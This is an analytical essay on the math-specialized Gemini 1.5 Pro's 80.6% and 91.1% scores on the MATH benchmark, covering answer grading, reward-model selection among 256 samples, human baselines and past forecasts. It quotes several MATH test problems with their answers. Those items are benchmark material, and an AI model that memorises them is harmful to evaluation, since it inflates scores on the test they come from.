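# The Math-Specialized Gemini 1.5 Pro's 91% on the MATH Benchmark (May 2024)

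## What the MATH benchmark asks and how answers are marked

MATH is a set of 12,500 mathematics problems, mostly in the style of American high-school contests, that researchers use to test AI language models. Each problem has one short final answer, so a program can mark a model's work. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a test of problem solving rather than routine calculation. The best model tested in that paper got 6.9% of the test problems right. In May 2024 Google reported that an unreleased, math-specialized version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 80.6% with one answer per problem, and 91.1% when a selection step picked one answer out of 256 attempts.

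### The problems

Hendrycks and colleagues list the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME among the sources of MATH's problems. The AMC exams are national multiple-choice contests, and the AIME is a harder exam for students who do well on them. MATH drops the multiple-choice format, so a model has to produce the answer itself. Of the 12,500 problems, 7,500 are for training and 5,000 for testing, and each has a step-by-step solution. Diagrams are written as drawing code, so a text-only model can attempt geometry problems.

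The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Within each subject, they are rated from Level 1 to Level 5 by how hard people find them. The first problems on the AMC 8, a middle-school contest, are often Level 1, and AIME problems are Level 5. Levels are relative to the subject, so a Level 5 prealgebra problem may well be easier than a Level 3 precalculus problem.

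In one of the easier examples in the paper, the solver must count the different pairs that Tom can choose from six marbles, of which three are yellow and indistinguishable and the others are red, green and blue. He can choose two yellow marbles or any of the six pairs of different colors, so the answer is 7. An even easier problem, labeled Level 1 in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset*, gives the chances that a spinner lands on two of its three regions, 1/3 and 5/12. The solver must find the remaining chance, 1/4. A much harder problem in the paper is to find the product of the real parts of the two complex solutions of x² + 2x = i. The solver has to complete the square, take square roots of 1 + i in polar form and apply a half-angle formula to reach (1 − √2)/2.

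"Competition problems" is a slightly loose description of MATH. Art of Problem Solving (2025), a company that teaches contest mathematics, sent a takedown notice to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The company had found that more than 10,000 of the 12,500 problems matched ones in Alcumus, its online practice system, almost word for word. By the company's account, some Alcumus problems come from contests, with permission, and its staff wrote others as teaching material, along with all the solutions. Hendrycks and colleagues had credited the problems to the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the AMC. The notice is one side of a copyright complaint, and it doesn't include a breakdown of how many problems came from contests and how many were written by staff. But one of its examples, a Level 3 vector problem, carries a staff member's name and a date in April 2019,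 so at least part of MATH probably never appeared in a contest.

### From a written solution to a mark

A program first finds the final answer, which MATH's own solutions put inside \boxed, a command in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. It then normalizes the answer by removing differences in notation that do not matter. Under the 2021 rules, spaces are irrelevant, units are optional, 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same number, and the factors of a polynomial may come in any order. Finally, the program compares the result with the reference answer. The score is the percentage of problems where the two match, and the reasoning before the final answer does not affect it.

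A worked failure on Vals AI's *MATH 500*, a page of results on a 500-problem sample of MATH, makes the consequence plain. The problem asks for the value of

1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°.

The model correctly replaced cos 10° with sin 80° and applied the identity 1/sin²θ = 1 + cot²θ to each term, which turned the sum into 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80°. It then calculated the three squares as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. Their sum, 8.998, suggests an exact value of 9 and an answer of 12. The model took the total to be 8, so it boxed 11 and scored zero, though a human examiner would probably have given it most of the marks.

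The rule also gives credit for a correct final answer reached by faulty reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues print a small 2021 model's solution to a problem that asks for the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b), given that a and b are positive, a > b and ab = 8. The model wrote a string of inequalities that do not follow from one another and boxed 8, which counts as correct because the minimum is 8.

It is harder to measure how often a correct answer comes from faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions line by line to find right answers that rested on skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations or misread concepts. They found such cases across the open models they tested and on all three of their problem sets, including 100 problems from MATH. The rate was lowest on MATH, the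 easiest set, and rose with difficulty. So a MATH score somewhat overstates the share of problems that a model solves soundly, though probably by less than a score on a harder test does. The study did not cover the newer models that reason at length before answering.

Errors by the marking program mostly lower a model's score. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers to MATH problems. They judged the checkers against GPT-4o's verdicts, which they had found to agree closely with human judgments. The answers the checkers accepted were almost always right, but the checkers accepted only 92% to 95% of the right answers. One checker, for example, rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4, the same angle in radians. If a checker rejects 5% of right answers, a model that gets 90% of the problems right will score 85.5%.

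Models lose more marks when they give answers in a form that the checking program does not look for. Hugging Face's public leaderboard used to require every response to end with a fixed sentence that stated the answer and added "I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of replacing the checker and marking 3,751 models again on the 1,324 test problems at Level 5. Models gained 61 problems on average, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because they usually put their answers in a box, which the old checker could not read.

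The most extreme case comes from a researcher's blog post, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), which reports three scores for the same 4,000 responses by Qwen3-8B to the 500-problem sample. A program that looked only for a line beginning "Answer:" gave 18.55%. Accepting boxed answers as well raised the score to 78.15%. A third program, which used computer algebra to test whether two expressions are equal, gave 96.35%. The algebraic check is the fairest of the three, but it accepts x² − 2x + 1 where the reference answer is (x − 1)². On a problem that asks for a factorization, a model could in principle earn the point by copying the expression from the question.

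No single marking procedure has replaced the original. Vals AI asks for a boxed answer and uses a grader from PRM800K, a later dataset of solutions with a label on every step, because it found the 2021 parser less reliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asks for a last line beginning "ANSWER:" and gives no points without one. It runs three scorers and normally plots the results from the one that uses a language model as judge. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) took the last boxed answer in each response and counted the response as wrong if it found none. Differences in marking alone can account for a gap of four or five points between two published MATH scores.

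### The scores of 2021

Formatting errors are unlikely to explain the low scores in the original paper, because Hendrycks and colleagues trained most of their models on MATH's answer format. They tested two families of OpenAI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training.

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
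| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | extra mathematics data, then MATH training problems | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | same | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | same | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | same | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | MATH training problems only | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | eight solved examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | eight solved examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

The best of these models scored only about 15% even on Level 1 problems, and about 4% on Level 5 problems. In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues gave a 0.7-billion-parameter model the whole reference solution except the final answer, and it still got only about 40% right.

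From these results they made a much-quoted extrapolation that, at the current trend, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The largest model in the table has fewer than 10¹². The estimate can be reconstructed from the GPT-2 rows. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a factor of 15, or about 1.18 tenfold increases, and it raised the score by 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 1.3 points per tenfold increase. Reaching 40% from 6.9% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion multiplied by 10²⁶ is about 10³⁵.

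This calculation assumes that accuracy keeps rising in a straight line against the logarithm of model size. The GPT-2 models show that trend over little more than one tenfold increase in size, and the calculation extends it over 26, so the exponent is very uncertain. With 5,000 test problems, chance could shift the 1.5-point gain by nearly a point either way, which by a rough calculation puts the exponent anywhere from about 25 to nearly 80. Even the smallest model in that range would be far too large to be practical, so the uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion.

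The other assumption, that everything except size stays as it was in 2021, matters much more. Hendrycks and colleagues made it openly, and offered the figure as a reason to look for new algorithms, not as a forecast of when models would reach 40%. Their own experiments gave reason to doubt that methods would stand still. After training on 23 gigabytes of extra mathematics exercises from Khan Academy and the computer algebra program Mathematica, the smallest GPT-2 performed about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not trained on them.

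"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" also tested having the 1.5-billion-parameter model write out a full solution before its answer. Accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, apparently because an early mistake led to errors in the rest of the solution. The paper suggested that written steps could help once models made fewer such mistakes. Its trend line is based on models that answered outright, so it doesn't cover models that do better when they work through a problem first.

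### The human scores

Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 random test problems to six people, who had one hour and no calculator. They scored 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18. The person who scored 8 did not like mathematics. One of the two who scored 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The claim that human experts score 90% on MATH comes from this result.

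The medalist's score of 18 out of 20 is weak support for a benchmark figure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%, using the Wilson method, a standard choice for small samples. That interval accounts only for chance in which 20 problems came up, not for differences between medalists, and only one medalist was tested. All six participants were computer science students, and four of them had co-written the paper, which described the exercise as a rough comparison. The problems also varied in difficulty. One was to find the other number whose square is 225, given that 15 is one such number, while another was to find the minimum of a sum of two square roots, one of which contains a further square root.

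The test conditions also lowered the scores. Participants had an hour for 20 problems, or three minutes each, and the medalist's two errors were arithmetic mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that experts could in theory reach 100% given enough time. The 90% is therefore one person's result under time pressure, and Google's 91.1% on MATH does not show that its model had overtaken expert mathematicians, even on problems of this kind.

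## How the 80.6% and 91.1% scores were produced

Google published both scores in May 2024, in a section on mathematical reasoning that it added to the technical report for its Gemini 1.5 models. According to Synthedia's newsletter article *Google Gemini 1.5 and Flash LLMs Show Significant Advances Hidden in Research*, the report grew from 77 pages in late April to 153 in May, and Google didn't mention the new research data when it presented the models at its developer conference. According to the added section, Google trained a math-specialized version of the general-purpose Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave it extra computation while answering, "allowing it to explore a wider range of possibilities." The stated aim was to imitate the long periods of thought that mathematicians go through before they write up a solution.

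The general Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.7% on MATH. The specialized model scored 80.6% when it wrote one solution to each problem. Google reached 91.1% by "sampling 256 solutions and selecting a candidate answer (rm@256)," according to the report quoted in Zafar's *Google's Special Secret A.I. Model Is Likely To Beat You At Hard Math*. Here "rm" stands for reward model, a second model trained to score candidate solutions.

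Google also reported results on four other tests, and the specialized model beat Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on all of them. One was the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems across two exams. The specialized model solved 7 with one sample and 8 with rm@256, while the general model solved 2, according to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Another was MathOdyssey, a set of 387 new problems that teachers and professors wrote at high-school, university and olympiad level. The specialized model scored 55.8% and the general model 45.0%, according to *MathOdyssey* (Fang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which works out to 216 problems against 174.

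The last two tests were HiddenMath and IMO-Bench, which Synthedia lists without scores. Zafar describes HiddenMath as an in-house set of problems the model had not seen in training. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes a suite called IMO-Bench, but its results are for later models and don't bear on the 2024 score.

### From many samples to one score

A language model can write a different solution each time it gets the same problem, because it samples its words partly at random. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the trigonometry problem described earlier, whose correct answer is 12. Three of its solutions give 12, five give 11 and two give 9. The credit it gets depends on how the tester uses the ten solutions.

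| Method | What the tester does | Credit for this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | takes one solution at random | 0.3 on average |
| Majority vote | takes the most common answer, 11 | 0 |
| Reward-model choice | takes the solution that the reward model scores highest | 1 if that solution ends in 12, otherwise 0 |
| Any-correct | checks whether 12 appears at all | 1 |

Majority vote fails here because the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right. It works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the seven wrong solutions had ended in seven different numbers, 12 would have won with three votes. In the same report, Google also used majority voting on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 85.9% to 91.7%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM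 on the market*.

A reward model can select a correct answer that only a minority of solutions reach, without seeing the reference answer. In the example, it would have to score at least one of the three correct solutions above all seven wrong ones. Some testers combine the two methods by adding up the reward scores of the solutions that reach each answer. If every correct solution scored 0.9 and every wrong one 0.4, the answer 12 would win with a total of 2.7 against 2.0 for 11. The label rm@256 could describe either picking the top-scoring solution or adding up the scores.

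The any-correct rate, or pass@k, is the most lenient of the four measures. If a model gets a problem right with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one right solution in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of p = 0.3 and N = 10, which makes the chance 97%. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't use this success rate, because they can't tell which solution to keep. It is an upper limit on the score from selecting a solution with a reward model, since a right answer can be selected only if it is among the samples. Google's 91.1% therefore implies that at least one of the 256 samples was right on at least 91.1% of the problems.

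### What the extra 255 samples bought

On the full test set of 5,000 problems, 80.6% is 4,030 right answers and 91.1% is 4,555. Sampling 256 solutions per problem instead of one, and selecting among them, added 525 right answers, or 54% of the 970 problems missed with one sample. This is a net gain, because the reward model may also have passed over right answers on problems that the single sample had solved. The specialized model had to generate 1.28 million solutions instead of 5,000, and the reward model had to score them.

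The 10.5-point gap between the scores is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems. If Google used all 5,000 problems, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.1 percentage points for the 80.6% score and ±0.8 for the 91.1% score. With a 500-problem sample, the margins would be ±3.5 and ±2.5 points. Differences in marking are a bigger concern when comparing either score with another laboratory's.

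On the AIME, however, selecting from 256 samples solved one more problem out of 30, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) lists AIME 2024 scores for a range of small models, and the spread in a model's score is usually larger than that. One model, for instance, scored 28.7% plus or minus 4.8 points. It is therefore unclear whether selection helped on the AIME at all. The increase from 2 problems to 7 with the specialized model is harder to attribute to chance.

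For each of the 445 MATH problems that the model still missed, either all 256 solutions were wrong or the reward model ranked a wrong solution above a right one. The coverage of Google's report doesn't give the share of problems with at least one right solution, which would show how many misses were of each kind. The problems clearly varied a lot in difficulty for the model, though. If it had had the same 80.6% chance on every problem, two attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them.

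### An earlier use of reward models on MATH

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) had already used reward models to choose among sampled solutions to MATH problems. The solutions came from a generator, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 trained further on mathematical text, which wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem. The researchers wanted to know which kind of reward model was best at finding a correct solution among these. They did not try to improve the generator by rewarding it for good solutions.

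"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model is trained on solutions that an automatic check has labeled right or wrong based only on the final answer, and it learns to predict that label. A process reward model learns from each step. People read the generator's solutions and marked every step as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution whose steps each get 0.95 scores about 0.60. If one of those steps got 0.1 instead, the score would fall to about 0.06.

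The labelers produced 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because each contained an error the model had missed. To get more training data, they also trained on 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems and tested only on the other 500. Later evaluations adopted these 500 problems as MATH-500.

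| How the answer was chosen from 1,860 solutions | Accuracy on the 500 problems |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The outcome reward model beat a plain vote by less than three points and the process reward model by almost nine. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of samples. Adding up the reward scores for each answer, as in the combined method above, did not noticeably improve the results.

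Lightman and colleagues also ran a test on 84 problems from recent AMC 10 and AMC 12 exams, with 100 samples per problem. Majority voting scored 32.8%, the outcome reward model 49.1% and the process reward model 53.2%. These problems were harder for the generator, and majority voting helps little when the most common answer is usually wrong.

Google's single-sample score is arguably more impressive than its 91.1%. The specialized Gemini got 80.6% with one attempt per problem. The GPT-4 generator had reached 78.2% a year before, with 1,860 attempts per problem and the best available reward model. The small difference between these scores isn't strong evidence that Gemini did better, because the test sets may differ and the 78.2%, measured on 500 problems, has a margin of error of more than three points.

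### When more samples stop helping

Google reported scores only for one sample and for 256, so we don't know how the score changed in between. Results for other models suggest that much of the improvement comes from the first few samples. Yang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, published MATH scores for mathematics models of several sizes, with one answer and with eight samples.

| Model | One answer | Majority vote of 8 | Reward-model choice from 8 |
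|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 75.8% | 80.3% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 83.6% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | 85.9% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Qwen2-Math, 72 billion (earlier version) | 84.0% | 86.8% | 86.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter model, which started a little above the specialized Gemini, cut its errors by 30% with eight samples. Google's system cut its errors by 54% with 32 times as many. The comparison is rough because the models and reward models differ. In the table, majority voting alone accounts for 3.5 of the 4.9 points that the 7-billion-parameter model gained, and for the earlier 72-billion-parameter model it did as well as the reward model. Without a majority-vote score for Gemini, we can't tell how much of its 10.5-point gain came from having a good reward model and how much from having 256 answers to count.

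Whether extra samples keep helping depends on the model that generates them. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compared several reward models on the output of a stronger generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a weaker one, MetaMath-Mistral-7B. With the stronger generator, accuracy leveled off after a small number of samples, whichever reward model was used. With the weaker one, it kept rising, because a weak generator often produces no correct solution in its first few attempts, and the reward model can't select one until there are more samples. Even the any-correct rate eventually flattens. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested 21 models with up to 1,024 samples on problems chosen to be hard, and found that most of the gain came at small sample budgets.

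Accuracy can even fall as samples are added, because a larger set contains more wrong solutions that look right. Suppose that one solution in 200 has an error so well hidden that the reward model gives it the top score. The chance of getting at least one such solution is 4% with 8 samples and 72% with 256. Researchers call the resulting decline overoptimization, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) traces it to the mismatch between the reward model's scores and correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that accuracy levels off or drops at roughly 64 to 256 samples, which puts Google's 256 at the upper end of the range. Yang and colleagues likewise saw little or no gain between 64 and 256 samples for some Qwen models on AIME and AMC problems. The specialized Gemini might have come close to 91% with far fewer samples.

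### What Google left out

Google did not publish most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the result. It did not disclose the specialized model's training data, how it built the reward model, or the cost of either the training or the 256 samples. The missing details about the reward model matter a good deal because two reward models in the 2023 study differed by almost six points on the same solutions.

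Synthedia remarked at the time that nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from extra training and how much from extra time to answer. The three MATH scores partly separate the two. Going from the general model to the specialized one added 12.9 points, and going from one sample to 256 added another 10.5. But the specialized model may also have written longer solutions than the general one, in which case some of the 12.9 points came from extra computation within a single attempt.

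Google never released the model, so outsiders couldn't check any of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Gemini 1.5 Report* (2024), a review he wrote within weeks, called the results on hidden benchmarks "a 'trust us' kind of situation." He presumed that Google was playing fair overall, partly because anyone could run the standard tests on its models. That reason applies to the Gemini models that people could use, one of which later scored 82.8% on MATH-500, according to Vals AI's *google gemini 1.5 pro 002*, but not to the specialized model, even on a public test like MATH.

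### "On par with a human-expert performance"

Google's report describes the 91.1% as "on par with a human-expert performance." That score matches the olympiad medalist's 18 out of 20, but the medalist's result has a wide margin of error that includes both 80.6% and 91.1%. Google could therefore have claimed parity for the single-sample score of 80.6% too. The medalist's score is too imprecise to refute the claim, and it gives the claim very little support for the same reason.

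The medalist and the model also worked under quite different conditions. The medalist had a time limit and gave one answer per problem. The model scored 91.1% by writing 256 full solutions per problem, from which a second model picked. One can defend this as a comparison of what each can do with its own resources, since computers work faster than people, but the 80.6% score is closer to a person's single attempt.

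The specialized model's results on harder problems in the same report count against a broad reading of the phrase. With 256 samples, it solved 8 of 30 AIME problems, or about four on a single 15-question exam. Mowshowitz, who had taken the AIME, wrote that even relatively good high-school students are lucky to get one or two right, and that getting half right puts a student in about the top 150 in the United States. The model did much better than most good students but much worse than the best. Its score was below expert level, even though the AIME is one of the contests from which MATH takes its hardest problems.

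Mowshowitz was impressed by the progress but worried that the model might be "brute forcing" contest problems through trial, error and pattern matching, in which case the skill wouldn't carry over to less standardized situations. He answered in the next line that everyone in the actual competitions uses exactly these tricks. That is a good reply if the concern is fairness, because contestants do test small cases, work backward from likely answers and recognize problem types they have drilled, and they don't lose points for it.

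It doesn't settle whether the training transfers, which was the worry. Contestants who rely on contest tricks may also struggle with unfamiliar mathematics. The 256 samples add a kind of trial and error that people don't have, because the model samples each solution separately and can't build on earlier ones, whereas a mathematician usually learns something from each failure. But repeated sampling can't explain the 80.6%, which the model reached with one attempt at each problem. The MathOdyssey result is some evidence that the training carried over. Those problems were new, about a quarter of them were at university level, and the specialized model led the general one by 10.8 points, not far below its 12.9-point lead on MATH.

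## Comparing the score with the 2021 and 2022 forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had released MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected about 31% for 2024. Forecasters who predicted again in 2022, after a large jump in the record, mostly expected about 80% for the same date.

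### Which results counted

Steinhardt's forecasting questions asked for the highest accuracy on MATH by a given date. A model could write out its working before it answered, and its developers could train it in any way that didn't use the test set. They didn't have to release the model, but they had to report its score in a published paper or through an official company channel. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases himself.

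Google's report came out in May 2024, before the June 30 cutoff, and the secrecy around the model did not disqualify its score. The rule set no limit on attempts per problem, so the score to compare with the forecasts is 91.1%, not 80.6%. This is consistent with 2022 and 2023, when the records both came from majority votes over many samples.

The ban on test data determined which score counted as the 2023 result. Lightman and colleagues had reported 69.6% with a majority vote and 78.2% with their process reward model, which they had trained partly on MATH test problems. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt disqualified the higher score and took 69.6% as the record. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, ran a matching set of questions, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*. The median forecast for 2023 was 76.3%, and the middle half of the crowd's distribution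 was 70.7% to 79.5%, so the official result fell just below that range. Some forecasters may have expected the 78.2% to count. Nobody outside Google can check whether the specialized Gemini complied with the same ban.

In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Steinhardt's written rule doesn't mention calculators, so this score was arguably eligible under it. One of MATH's creators argued in the comments on Steinhardt's post that running code shouldn't count, because a short script can solve many AIME problems by trying a thousand possible answers. The calculator ban dated from early 2022 and belonged to a different Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which later resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024.

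On the Metaculus page for Steinhardt's questions, the 91.1 listed for 2024 is the median of the crowd's predictions, with quartiles of 88.5 and 92.9. Because it appears directly after the resolved 2023 result, readers could mistake it for confirmation that Google's score settled the 2024 question. The forecasters may well have moved toward Google's score after they saw it. Under the written rule, Google's 91.1% would be the 2024 record unless someone published a higher eligible score by June 30.

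### The 2021 forecasts

| By June 30 of | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | 48.6 |
| 2024 | 31% | 91.1% | 60.1 |
| 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least 42.8 |

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that was trained further on mathematical and technical text. According to the 2021 trend line, a model would have needed about 10³⁵ parameters to reach even 40%.

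In 2021, Steinhardt found the forecasts surprisingly high. He had expected MATH to stay hard for years, and he called the prediction of more than 50% by 2025 a big update. He wrote that a system that got half the problems right would impress him, and one that got 80% right would make him "super-impressed." He calculated that the forecasts were consistent with 80% by about 2028 and wrote, "This still just seems wild to me." The specialized Gemini passed 80% about four years earlier than that, with one answer per problem. Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have guessed even lower, but he had no recorded predictions to back this up. He did recall being told that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

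A median doesn't show how wrong a forecast was. Someone who expects 31% but gives a one-in-ten chance to 90% or more has made a defensible forecast that turned out badly. The Hypermind forecasters gave such high scores a much smaller chance. Their range for 2025 ran from about 40% to 60%, so Gemini's 2024 score was about 30 points above the top of their range for the following year. For 2022, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), many of them thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely.

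The forecasters underestimated language models in particular, rather than AI in general. Steinhardt had also asked them about MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and about two tests of computer vision. Their MMLU forecast for 2022 was 57.1%, another large underestimate, as the actual result was 67.5%. But on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures, the best system reached 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

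Google released Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the question closed, and the comparison for that year depends heavily on that timing. If Google had waited until July 1, the record would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked too optimistic. The conclusion that forecasters expected much slower progress is safer because it also holds in 2023 and 2024, by wider margins.

### The forecasts made after Minerva

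By July 2022 forecasters could base their predictions on a score of 50.3%, and their predictions for June 2024 rose accordingly. Steinhardt, the Metaculus crowd and the participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament all made forecasts for that date. In the tournament, held in 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) made predictions and tried to change each other's minds.

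| Forecaster | When | Median for June 2024 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus crowd | July 2022 | 83% | not reported |
| Steinhardt | 2022 | 80.7% | 97.5% |
| Tournament experts | around October 2022 | 80% | 95% |
| Tournament superforecasters | around October 2022 | below 80% | between 88.9% and 95% |
| Metaculus crowd | August 2023 | 88.9% | not reported |

The superforecasters' figures are inferred from comparisons Steinhardt made in 2023. The Metaculus crowd's median forecast was then 88.9%, and the crowd gave the score a 15% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile and a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters'. The superforecasters' 95th percentile must therefore lie between 88.9% and 95%. Steinhardt also noted that the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was wider for the superforecasters than for the experts, for whom it was 15 points, so the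 superforecasters' median must be below 80%.

Without selection among 256 samples, the specialized Gemini scored 80.6%, which was close to the 2022 medians and only a tenth of a point from Steinhardt's. With selection, it scored 91.1%, about 8 points above the Metaculus median and 11 above the experts'. These gaps are more significant than they may seem, because there was little room left above 83%. The Metaculus median implied that the best system would miss 17% of the problems, and Google's missed 8.9%. The selection counts under the rule, so the 2022 medians were too low. The 2021 forecast of 31% was far too low either way, by almost 50 points without selection and by 60 with it.

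The 2022 forecasts look better when judged by their full distributions than by their medians. Google's score was inside both Steinhardt's range and the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts gave the MATH outcome a probability of 21.4% and the superforecasters gave it 9.3%. These are presumably the probabilities of a score at least that high, which is consistent with 91.1% lying between the experts' median and their 95th percentile.

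Across many questions, events given a 9.3% chance should happen fairly often, so this one miss is weak evidence about the superforecasters' accuracy. But they also gave only 7.2% to the MMLU outcome, 20.1% to the result on a reading-comprehension test, and 2.3% to an AI system's reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. All four errors were in the same direction, which suggests that the superforecasters expected slower progress in AI than occurred, though the errors aren't independent because the same advances in language models contributed to all four results. Across all 38 questions that had resolved, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate.

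Forecasts in the tournament's first round depended heavily on knowing about Minerva. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, less than five points above the score Google had just reported for Minerva. Steinhardt acknowledged that some of them might have run out of time, but still took the low figure as a sign of poorly calibrated intuitions. The experts' first forecasts were much higher. Minerva came out close to the deadline, and the experts may have heard about it sooner.

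For June 2023, Steinhardt's median forecast was 73%, the Metaculus crowd's was 74% and Hypermind's was 64.1%. The actual MATH result, 69.6%, fell at Steinhardt's 41st percentile, so he had slightly overestimated progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* wrongly cites this percentile as a case of forecasters underestimating progress "again." Steinhardt did underestimate progress on MMLU, where the result fell at his 66th percentile.

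Steinhardt based his 2023 forecast partly on a simple extrapolation. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month between March 2021 and June 2022. He assumed it would continue at 60% of that pace, because scores on other benchmarks had usually slowed after an early jump, and got 71%. Extending the same slower line for another year gives 92% in June 2024, about a point from Google's score. Such a line is unreliable near a ceiling, and this one passes 100% before the end of 2024. Still, it suggests that the forecasters who expected a further slowdown were reasonable to do so but expected it too early. According to the institute, individual forecasters in the tournament as a whole failed to beat an algorithm that just continued the current trend.

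### Why the 2021 forecasts were so low

Hypermind's interface limited how widely forecasters could spread their predictions. Eli Lifland, a participant, complained in 2021 that this made his forecasts narrower than he wanted. Steinhardt's $5,000 prize pool for the four MATH questions also averaged only about $20 per person per question, too little to pay for much research.

These problems probably account for only a small part of the error. Lifland later put a 90% chance on Minerva's score landing above his 95th percentile even if the spread of his forecast had not been limited. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, for a separate prediction of the best MATH score in 2026. The group used a tool that accepted any distribution, and Minerva's 50.3% fell at around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast, so it had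 given roughly a one-in-four chance of a higher score by 2026.

The shortage of data is a better explanation. The few scores published by 2021 barely rose with model size, but so few points are weak evidence that a trend will stay flat. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. On MATH, it rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about sixteen months. A forecaster who had looked up cases like LAMBADA would have had reason to put some probability on a large jump. However, the comparison came up only after Minerva, and it is easier to pick the right precedent in hindsight.

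The forecasters also couldn't easily have foreseen the methods. Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, its largest language model at the time, on scientific papers and web pages with their mathematical notation intact. Earlier data collection had often stripped that notation out. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, though the best published evidence on this in 2021 had been discouraging, since writing out the steps had lowered GPT-2's score. A majority vote then chose among Minerva's answers, which added almost 17 points. With one sample, it would have scored about 34%, still well over twice the forecast. Size contributed less, as the largest version scored only 7 points more than one with 62 billion parameters.

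In July 2022, Steinhardt estimated that if the largest Minerva model made 256 attempts at each problem, at least one would be correct for around 80% of the problems. A better way of choosing among the attempts could therefore raise the score, and he ranked this first among the likely improvements. He could easily imagine a gain of 8 points and put the upper limit at 25.

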